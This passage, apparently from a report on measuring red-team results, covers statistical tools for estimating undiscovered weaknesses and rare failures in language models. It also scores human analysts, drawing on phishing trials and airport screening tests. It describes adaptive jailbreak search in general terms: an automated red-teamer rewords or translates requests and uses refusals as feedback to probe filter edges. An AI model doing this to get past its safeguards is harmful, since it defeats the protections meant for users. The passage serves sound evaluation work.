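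Even a 1% failure rate matters for a widely used system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At 1%, a million requests would produce 10,000 failures. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

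The limit also assumes that graders notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader misses a third of failures, as FAR.AI's did in biology, the limit rises from 3 / *n* to 4.5 / *n*. The trials must also be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 requests make 300 trials, but if the outcome depends almost entirely on the request, they provide little more information than 30 independent trials, and the limit is close to 10%.

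Even a perfect set of random trials can't put an upper limit on how often attackers who search for weaknesses will succeed. A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and someone who tries 300 at random will fail about 97% of the time. A thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 40 tries. A model's refusals can give an attacker similar feedback. In more than 84% of its sessions, Anvil made at least five attempts in a row to find the edge of what the filters allowed, often by rewording or translating the same request.

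Software testers have the same difficulty with tools that learn from earlier results. The chance of discovering a particular error rises as the search goes on, which Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Adaptive search made a large difference in the Italian institute's study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, also published as *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026). The models stopped nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, but adaptive search still succeeded.

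The rule of three can cover adaptive attackers if each complete search counts as one trial. If 20 red teamers each spend 40 hours and all fail, up to about 14% of comparable red teamers might still succeed in the same time. Only two teams took part in the clean round against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so up to 78% of such teams might still succeed (author's calculation). If the round's 42,000 requests had been independent, the limit would be one success in 14,000 requests. Anvil did break the individual test tasks on which outside experts had failed, although that is easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

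### Estimating a total from two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If half the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish. This method, capture-recapture, also works for weaknesses if two red teams search separately:

estimated total = found by first team × found by second team / found by both

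Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses in the reports desk's assistant and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses. Since it found 15, the total would be about 30. The two lists together contain 25 different weaknesses, so about five have not yet been found.

Anthropic published figures that allow the same calculation for attack strategies. When it compared Anvil with human testers, it sorted their attacks into 54 kinds of strategy. Both sides used 30 of these, people alone used 18 and Anvil alone used 6. People therefore used 48 and Anvil 36, which gives:

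48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58

By this estimate, the two sides together missed only about four strategies (author's calculation). The standard error of about 2.5 reflects only chance variation, and the estimate has larger problems.

The two searches were not fully independent. Researchers could give Anvil starting strategies, such as splitting a request over several turns or writing it in a foreign language. Human testers are likely to try these too, so the hints increase the overlap and lower the estimate. If Anvil used half of the 30 shared strategies only because of such hints, it would have found 21 without them, including 15 that people also found. The estimate would then be 48 × 21 / 15, or about 67, and the number missed would be 13.

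The estimate can be far too low even if the teams share no ideas, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. Each of two teams finds an easy one with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.05. On average, each team finds 22 weaknesses, and 16.4 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 30 instead of 100.

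The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the strategies. Anthropic had Claude summarise the methods in a sample of attack records and group them. Suppose a stricter reader decided that people and Anvil had used different methods in 10 of the 30 shared groups, and split each of those groups in two. People would still have 48 strategies and Anvil 36, but only 20 would be shared. The estimated total would rise to 86, with 22 missed instead of four, even though the attacks were the same. Sampling can also inflate the estimate, because a strategy that both sides used may appear in only one side's sample.

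For these reasons, 58 should be read as a rough minimum for this grouping rather than a count of the strategies that exist. It also doesn't measure severity. The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used, so even if few strategies are missing, they could include some of the most effective.

### Discovery curves and findings seen once

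A programme with only one search can use a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct weaknesses found against the effort spent. The curve usually flattens as the red team keeps finding the same weaknesses. Suppose the desk's red team has misled the assistant 100 times. The first 50 successes revealed 11 distinct weaknesses, and the next 50 revealed only three more. Five of the 14 weaknesses appeared just once.

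The Good–Turing estimate uses those five to predict how the curve will continue:

chance that the next success reveals a new weakness ≈ findings seen once / all findings

Here it is 5 / 100, or 5%, so another 20 successes should reveal about one new weakness. This works because a success picked at random from the 100 has a 5% chance of being the only example of its weakness, in which case the other 99 would not have revealed that weakness. After 99 successes, then, the chance that the next one would reveal a new weakness was about 5%. That chance can only fall as more weaknesses become known, so after 100 successes the estimate is on average slightly too high.

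The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, tested it on a simulated program with 20 equally common bugs. After 50 bug reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance of meeting an unseen bug averaged 7.7%. They describe the estimate as a conservative upper bound, which holds on average, but it was at least as high as the true chance in only 57% of these simulations, so a sponsor who wants a safe limit has to add a margin.

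To use the method, a red team must record every success, including repeats. If it lists each weakness only once, every finding will appear to have occurred once and the estimate will be 100%. The estimate applies only to further attacks of the same kind. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make this point about fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer's records can show how likely the fuzzer is to hit a new bug, but not how likely a user is to hit one.

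These methods have been tested most thoroughly in fuzzing. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each distinct program behaviour as a species and used ecologists' estimators. When the fuzzer AFL was run on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months, the estimates were reasonably accurate, even though AFL adapts its inputs to earlier results. However, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues later reported that the bias from this kind of adaptation prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach.

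A red team that has had no successes can also use Böhme's approach, by sorting all the responses it receives, including refusals, into kinds. A successful attack would produce a new kind of response, so the chance of a success on the next attempt can't exceed the chance of seeing a new kind. If 4 of 1,000 responses are the only ones of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new kind is about 0.4%. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.3% on the chance of a success, but the Good–Turing estimate also shows whether the attacks are still producing new kinds of response.

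In AI red teaming, "coverage" often has a simpler meaning, such as the number of threat categories in which a search has found a weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures it this way, using six categories. A search can therefore score six out of six after finding one weakness in each, however many remain.

*ARES* (2026), which describes a system for attacking and repairing models, concludes that the repair eliminated the vast majority of discoverable vulnerabilities. The system's discovery rate fell from 63.5% on the original model to 4.3% after the repair. This drop is good evidence that the repair works against attacks like those in the second round, but much weaker evidence about weaknesses that only a different method would discover. A second, independent search would be a better test of those.

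### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a test will probably contain none, although they will occur once millions of people use the system. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures from a small test. A system that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer if the request is repeated a thousand times, so each request has its own probability *p* of producing a harmful answer. They measure *p* for every request in the test and examine how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases.

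An invented example shows the pattern they look for. Each time the requests become ten times rarer, −ln *p* halves:

| Rarity of the request | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.5 | 61% |

A test of 1,000 requests can supply the first two rows, and extending the pattern gives the others. To extend it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The pattern becomes a straight line when these scores are plotted against the logarithm of rarity, and they fit that line to the ten highest scores.

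They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

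Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. They did not study attackers who adapt, or requests that differed in kind from those in the test.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. The method samples from a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 50 of 500 answers from the altered copy are harmful, and each was 200 times less likely under the original, the estimated rate of harmful answers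 from the original is (50 / 500) / 200, or 0.05%. The method requires access to the model's internal workings.

Angell and colleagues also showed that asking a model each question only once can miss many harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 plain requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Some of that rise may come from false alarms, as with Best-of-N. Their forecast for unseen requests was accurate, but the test was easy because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so versions of the same request would usually have appeared on both sides of the split.

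In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave the forecast of Jones and colleagues a harder test. They applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such forecasts can fail because the highest scores may not follow a straight line, or because the small test may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of request. If such requests make up 0.32% of the total, a test of 44 requests will include none of them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 requests will include about three.

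One model wrote all the requests in the original test from similar instructions, so they were much more alike, which may be why the method did better there. A programme with a large archive of attacks can check the method by forecasting from 1,000 old attempts and comparing the forecast with the rest of the archive. A good match would support using the forecast for more attacks of the same kinds, but not for kinds the red team has yet to invent.

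Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its worst failures follow the forecast. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. They warn that a model trained this way might learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. In a version of the game with 4-billion-parameter models, they checked 8,064 longer replies from each model, original and trained. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the trained model in none.

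## Scoring human analysts under repeated attack

The reports desk can attack a frozen copy of its spring assistant again in autumn, but its analysts will have changed by then. To measure their improvement, the desk needs a score that separates better judgment from greater suspicion. It also needs a test design that separates learning from other causes of a higher score, such as analysts remembering old cases, talking to one another or leaving.

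Staff score the analysts by comparing their decisions with the red team's record of its planted cases. They also need genuine items that somebody has checked. Otherwise, an analyst who correctly rejects a real hostile report that the red team didn't know about will seem to have made a mistake.

### Discernment and suspicion

An analyst who rejects a planted report scores a hit, and one who accepts it scores a miss. Rejecting a genuine report is a false alarm. Suppose the desk's results, including false alarms, are:

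| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Planted reports rejected, of 40 | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) |
| Genuine reports rejected, of 160 | 16 (10%) | 48 (30%) |

The analysts caught eight more planted reports but rejected 32 more genuine ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, shows whether they became better at telling the two apart. It assumes that every report arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the analyst rejects those above a personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by hostile reports and by genuine ones:

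d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

- Spring: z(0.6) − z(0.1) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53
- Autumn: z(0.8) − z(0.3) = 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37

The analysts' hit rate rose, but they became slightly worse at telling planted reports from genuine ones. If they had still told them apart as well as they did in spring, and had only become suspicious enough to reject 30% of genuine reports, they would have caught 84% of the planted ones.

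A second number, the criterion *c*, measures reluctance to raise an alarm. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and it fell from 0.51 to −0.16. With this many reports, the standard error is about 0.17 for the change in *c* and 0.35 for the change in d′. The analysts have clearly become more suspicious, but the results provide no evidence that they have become more discerning, since d′ fell slightly and the drop could easily be chance.

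The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies as much among genuine reports as among hostile ones. If it varies more among the hostile ones, d′ falls whenever analysts lower their threshold, even if they distinguish the two kinds of report as well as before. The desk can check the assumption by asking analysts how confident they are in each decision, which shows how they would have performed at several thresholds.

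More suspicion is sometimes what a desk needs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing people who work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold. Without rewards for correct decisions, it becomes:

β = (share genuine / share hostile) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

An analyst should reject a report if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a hostile report as from a genuine one. Suppose a miss harms the desk eight times as much as a false alarm. In the test, where a fifth of the reports are hostile, β is 4 × 1/8, or 0.5. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 8, the analysts' errors total 144 in spring and 112 in autumn, so their extra suspicion reduced the overall harm. But if only one report in 100 is hostile in ordinary work, β is about 12, and the total per 200 reports would be about 26 at the spring hit and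 false-alarm rates and 63 at the autumn rates.

A change of assistant can also shift the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that neither people's accuracy nor how often they agree with an AI reveals such a shift. A desk that installs a new assistant between rounds should therefore report *c* as well as d′.

### When analysts give probabilities

Some analysts give a probability that a report is hostile instead of accepting or rejecting it. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the report is hostile and 0 if it is genuine. Lower scores are better.

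Suppose an analyst gives 40 of 200 reports a 90% chance of being hostile and the other 160 a 10% chance. Of the first group, 30 turn out to be hostile, and of the second group, 10 do. The analyst leaned the right way on 180 reports, with a squared error of 0.01 each, and the wrong way on 20, with a squared error of 0.81 each:

Brier score = (180 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) / 200 = 0.09

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. This analyst's probabilities were too high in both groups. Only 75% of the reports rated at 90% were hostile, as were about 6% of those rated at 10%. Stating 75% and 6.25% instead would have lowered the score from 0.09 to about 0.084, so most of the score comes from failing to separate hostile reports from genuine ones, and only a little from poor calibration.

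An analyst can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in deciding which reports to reject. This would be true of someone who gave every report a 20% chance of being hostile, since 40 of the 200 are. That person's Brier score would be 0.16.

The Brier score also depends on the share of reports that are hostile. If only 2% were, an analyst with no skill could score about 0.02 by giving every report a 2% chance of being hostile. A desk that plants fewer cases in autumn will probably see better scores for this reason alone. It should compare each round's score with the score an analyst would get by always giving that round's overall share as the probability. Here, the analyst's 0.09 is 44% lower than that baseline of 0.16.

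### Making rounds equally hard

Planted cases vary in difficulty, so analysts can score higher on an easier set even if their judgment hasn't improved. Organisations that send staff simulated phishing emails have the same problem. NIST slides on the subject show click rates ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%.

The Phish Scale, set out in a user guide from NIST (2023), rates how hard an email is for people to detect. Raters count the cues that could give the email away, such as errors, and judge how well its story fits the recipient's work. An email about an unpaid invoice, for example, fits the work of an accounts clerk better than that of a gardener. Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale*, a summary by a training company, shows how the two ratings combine:

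| Cues | Close fit | Medium fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderate |
| Some | Very difficult | Moderate | Moderate to least difficult |
| Many | Moderate | Moderate | Least difficult |

The reports desk could rate its planted reports in a similar way. Suppose half of the 40 spring reports were hard and half easy, and the analysts caught 8 of the hard ones and 16 of the easy ones. In autumn only 8 of the 40 were hard, and the analysts caught 4 of those and 28 of the 32 easy ones. The overall hit rate rose from 60% to 80%. But the analysts caught 50% of the hard reports and 87.5% of the easy ones in autumn, which would have given an overall rate of about 69% if the mix had still been half and half, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the easier mix.

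Raters should judge how hard each report is before the test, without knowing which round it is for. If they see the results first, they may call a report hard because analysts missed it.

The desk can also measure difficulty directly if enough people see each item. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) calculated how often airport screeners missed each of the fake weapons and bombs that software added to X-ray images, using at least 29 showings of every item. The desk should take its difficulty figures from an earlier round or from people outside the desk. Miss rates from the current round would hide improvement, because an item looks easier once people get better at finding it.

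### How rarity changes decisions

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the cases contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift in *c* of 1.8 standard deviations. They found no reliable change in d′. The average shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, but its direction was consistent. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

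The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeatedly being told there was no target teaches people to expect none. Summaries after a block of decisions did not have this effect, but the evidence comes from a single publication.

These experiments involved searching images, and their results may not carry over fully to reading reports. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. When one category became rare, people began to include more borderline items in it, the opposite of what happens in visual search. The desk should therefore measure its own analysts' threshold at different planting rates.

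Planting cases also changes the behaviour that the desk wants to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a T, the students found more Ts in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms.

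In another experiment, 160 students looked for both T and O. When all the extra trials contained one letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, which may explain why. A desk that plants only forged invoices may make its analysts better only at spotting forged invoices.

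Other studies offer less support for planting test cases. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets in an earlier experiment raised false alarms as well as hits. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan.

The share of planted cases should stay the same in every round and, if the desk has time, be close to the share of real attacks. The 20% share in the desk's test may put analysts on much higher alert than their ordinary work does. A more realistic share would take longer to test, because at 2.9% the desk would need about 1,380 reports to include 40 planted cases.

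### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have run this kind of test for many years. Threat image projection adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals whether the threat was a projection. It also records every projected threat that the screener misses.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added threat images to 2.9% of bags. The average hit rate rose over time and was below 90% only in the first two and a half years.

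The rise does not prove that the screeners learned to detect threats better. They could have become familiar with the images, because the airport drew on collections of about 1,000 each and replaced at least 10% a year. Training, experience and staff selection could also have raised the hit rate. Buser and colleagues could not separate these effects.

They could not calculate d′ either, because they had no usable false-alarm rate. The system gave only total numbers of rejected bags without a projection, and screeners had rejected many of those for other good reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. So the screeners may simply have pressed the button more often. To measure false alarms, the airport would have needed to show them complete images of bags known to be harmless.

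The scores did predict performance against real objects. The airport sent people through its checkpoints with hidden weapons and fake bombs, and Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these covert tests with the screeners' projection scores. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the object. Screeners found 79% of the objects in covert tests, which was lower than their hit rate on projections. The projections were therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstated how many real threats they would catch.

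Unrealistic images may explain part of this difference. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% showed a visible fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images with threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those with threats projected onto bags. A screener who learns to notice such faults will score better without becoming better at finding real weapons.

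In the first half-year, it took 93 planted cases per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners rather than chance. By the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners now scored close to the maximum and were hard to tell apart.

At the reports desk, 40 planted reports split among 20 analysts gives each analyst two. If the airport's first figures applied, scores based on two reports would have a reliability of about 0.05. An analyst who caught both would have a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one case, which lowers the rate to 2.5 / 3, or 83%, and makes z finite, but the score is still based on only two reports. After one round, the desk can score its analysts as a group but can't rank them.

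Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, examined 642,035 projections at a European airport. Screeners caught slightly more in a quiet remote room than at the checkpoint, and slightly fewer as a session went on, especially when they were busy. Both effects were small compared with the differences between screeners, so a change in who takes the test could easily affect scores more than a change in shifts or rooms.

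### What can pass for learning

People often do better on a test the second time because they know how it works. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US Congress's audit office, describes an example at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. In 2015 the TSA began allowing screeners up to two practice runs before each scored practical test, and split its annual exam into quarterly parts. Pass rates rose, and officials credited the new format. Evaluators can reduce this effect by letting everyone practise on unscored cases before the first round and keeping the format the same afterwards. They can measure how much practice still contributes by giving both tests to a group that doesn't receive the training.

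Analysts may also remember the answers to repeated items, whereas a programme can reuse anchor items unchanged for an AI model that keeps no memory of them. To avoid this problem, the desk can write two sets of reports and give half the analysts set A in spring and set B in autumn, and the other half the reverse. Nobody sees the same report twice, and any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out because each set appears in both rounds. This works only if analysts don't discuss the reports between rounds, since otherwise they will already know some of the answers in autumn.

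Warnings between colleagues have spoiled real tests. AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* reports that screeners from Jackson, Mississippi, saw covert testers while working temporarily at two other airports in 2004. They warned their colleagues in Jackson, where the testers went next. In response, the TSA stopped scheduling tests at nearby airports for about the same time.

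Superiors can also warn staff about a test. According to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009), a TSA official emailed staff in April 2006 about a secret test, describing how it would work and what the testers looked like.

Such leaks can distort results for years. GAO reports that the TSA hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports in 2015. Screeners did worse against the contractor than they had against local testers. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. The contractor may also have run the tests more strictly, so the leaks may not explain the whole gap.

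Outsiders should therefore plant the cases at random times and give different analysts different cases. The desk can look for leaks by checking whether analysts catch a case more often after its first appearance. If they do, the desk should score only first appearances.

Regression to the mean is harder to notice. Analysts with very low scores usually had bad luck as well as weak skills, and their luck will probably be better next time. Suppose the average score is 80% and the test has a reliability of 0.7. Analysts who scored 60% would then be expected to average about 66% in the next round without any training, since 80 − 0.7 × 20 = 66. With a reliability of 0.05, their expected average would be 79%.

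European and US rules both send screeners with low projection scores for extra training. Some of those scores are low by chance, so the screeners will on average seem to benefit even if the training is useless. To avoid this, the desk can use one test to choose people for training and a second test as the baseline for measuring their progress. Better still, it can train a random half of the low scorers first and compare them with the rest.

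The average also rises when weaker analysts leave. Suppose 20 analysts have an average hit rate of 60%, and four who average 35% leave. The remaining 16 average about 66%, though none of them has learned anything. GAO notes that the TSA can remove screeners who repeatedly fail the annual exam, so this selection effect is likely there. To measure learning, the desk should compare the same people in both rounds. It should report the average for the whole desk separately, because a desk with better staff will still catch more hostile reports.

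### How the treatment of analysts affects the data

Covert testing involves deceiving people at work. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the airport was testing them, but not which bags contained projections. Telling analysts from the start that some cases are planted is fairer than keeping the whole programme secret. It also gives better data, because analysts who discovered a secret programme between spring and autumn would probably change their threshold.

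Punishing people for low scores gives them a reason to warn colleagues and to reject anything doubtful. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching that level at their airport took an average of 214 projections per half-year. Stress can also distort scores. TSA officials told GAO that they changed the annual exam partly because screeners said it caused unnecessary anxiety that affected their performance.

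The desk must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted report. Withdrawing the report immediately after the analyst's decision reveals the answer, and frequent feedback may shift the analyst's threshold. The desk can avoid this by withdrawing the report quietly and explaining the results at the end of the round. It should then tell analysts what they missed and not reuse those reports in later tests.

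A test that looks like a real attack can also set off a real warning. *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, traced the origin of the TSA's 2006 email. An official who had received messages describing the tests asked for approval to alert the airports. He said he had thought people outside the government might be running the tests without authorisation. The desk should name one senior person, outside the group being tested, who knows the schedule. Analysts can report a suspected attack to that person, who can check whether it is real before anyone warns the whole desk.

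## What testing and training have done for human judgment

The reports desk trained its analysts over the summer, and its sponsors may assume that such training works. Randomised trials are the best way to test this, because practice, luck and staff turnover should affect the trained and untrained groups alike.

Researchers have run some of the largest trials on phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers red-team their own staff by sending them simulated phishing emails. Anyone who falls for one usually lands on a web page that explains the mistake, a method known as embedded training.

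### Trials of simulated phishing

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails, and the company recorded "dangerous actions", such as entering a password on a fake website. A random half of the employees saw a training page after each dangerous action, and the other half did not.

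The half assigned to training performed 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the other half's 2,155. The difference is about one extra action for every 100 emails sent. Reading the training page was optional, and some people may have misunderstood it. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so misunderstanding is a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference.

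Warnings displayed above the emails worked much better. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while a group of the same size who saw short warnings clicked 1,427 times. However, the company put these warnings only on its simulated attacks. A real filter would also flag some genuine emails and miss some hostile ones, so its warnings would probably help less.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which part of embedded training has an effect. They sent three simulated emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some of those who failed a test saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, which warned that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group did not learn that they had failed. The table covers people who failed at least once:

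| Group | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The training page reduced repeat failures by a statistically significant amount, but most of the difference is in the last column, which compares ten people with one. The warning email prevented failures about as well as the page did, and was better at preventing clicks. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training helps by reminding people of the threat, and that its content adds little. This fits the results, but the email also contained a threat of consequences and involved the manager, so the trial can't separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of fear.

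In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of embedded training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the emails, the odds of failing were 9.5% lower, with a 95% interval from 5% to 14%.

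The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their login account, compared with 31% for one about vacation policy. If the organisation had sent the vacation email first and the login email last, without a control group, it would have seen the failure rate fall by 29 percentage points and might well have credited the training.

The average gain of 1.7 points also understates the effect on people who saw the training, because employees saw it only after failing. The share who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% at the end of the first month to 56% at the end of the eighth. If that share rose steadily, about 30% of employees in the training groups had already seen a training page when a typical later email arrived. A gain of 1.7 points across all employees would then mean a gain of roughly 6 points among those who had seen one (author's calculation).

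Few people paid much attention to the pages. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the training sessions. Completing an interactive lesson was associated with 19% lower odds of failing later. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish a lesson, but Ho and colleagues argue against that explanation because people who finished a static page did not do better later. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since interactive lessons required an answer to every question and the people who finished them may have been unusually diligent.

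### What defenders of the training reply

A voluntary page may hardly count as training. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested mandatory courses at a US financial technology firm. About 6,000 employees took a video course with a quiz, another 6,000 took the same course plus interactive exercises, and a control group of 462 took neither until the trial was over. Everyone then received one simulated email. Training had no significant effect on how many people clicked or reported the email. More people clicked when the email was harder, as rated on the Phish Scale, with 7% clicking on easy emails and 15% on hard ones.

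The title is stronger than the trial's evidence supports. With 462 people in the control group and a click rate near 10%, the margin of error is almost three percentage points either way (author's calculation), so the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the one Ho and colleagues found. The trial is better evidence that the exercises added little to the videos, since both groups in that comparison were large.

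In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, responds to Ho and colleagues. Grimes argues that such studies are limited and do not run the training as KnowBe4 recommends, with a simulated attack at least once a month. Grimes also says that the share of people who click falls from more than 30% among new customers to under 5%, and that fewer than 3% of customers have had a data breach while they were customers. Grimes acknowledges being biased.

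The objection about frequency hardly applies to UC San Diego Health, which sent its emails roughly once a month. Its separate annual course used KnowBe4's material, and Ho and colleagues found no relation between how recently employees had taken the course and how often they failed the email tests.

KnowBe4's customer figures are hard to interpret because they compare the same organisations before and after training. *Research finds training can produce huge reductions in phishing success* reports that KnowBe4's 2025 benchmark fell from 33.1% to under 5% within a year, a drop of 86%. Real learning could explain the fall, but so could easier emails, the departure of careless staff or growing familiarity with the tests' style. The breach figures have a similar weakness, because companies that buy security training may also spend more on other defences.

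KnowBe4's *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* (2023), an analysis of more than 32 million users, adds that groups tested frequently did better. Both sides may be partly right. If training works mainly as a reminder, monthly tests could keep people alert for as long as the tests continue, even if nobody learns much. A trial that randomly assigned departments to monthly, quarterly or no tests, then gave them all the same unfamiliar attack, would help settle whether more frequent testing helps.

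Phishing trials also tend to leave out false alarms, such as genuine emails that employees ignore or report, so even a large fall in clicks could mean only that employees have become more suspicious of all emails.

### Why company records mislead

Most employers have no control group and must rely on their records. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, show how much the estimated effect of training then depends on the method of analysis. They studied 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a training page. After a click, 20.0% of people clicked on the next email, compared with 9.3% after not clicking.

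Much of this gap exists because some people click more than others. An obvious remedy is to compare each person only with themselves, but this implausibly suggested that a click followed by training lowered the chance of clicking next time by 8.8 percentage points. Such a comparison can make training look effective even when people click at random. Suppose an employee receives ten emails and clicks only on the fifth. The employee ignores the sixth, so the click rate after a click is zero. Eight emails follow an ignored one, and the employee clicks on one of those eight, a rate of 12.5%.

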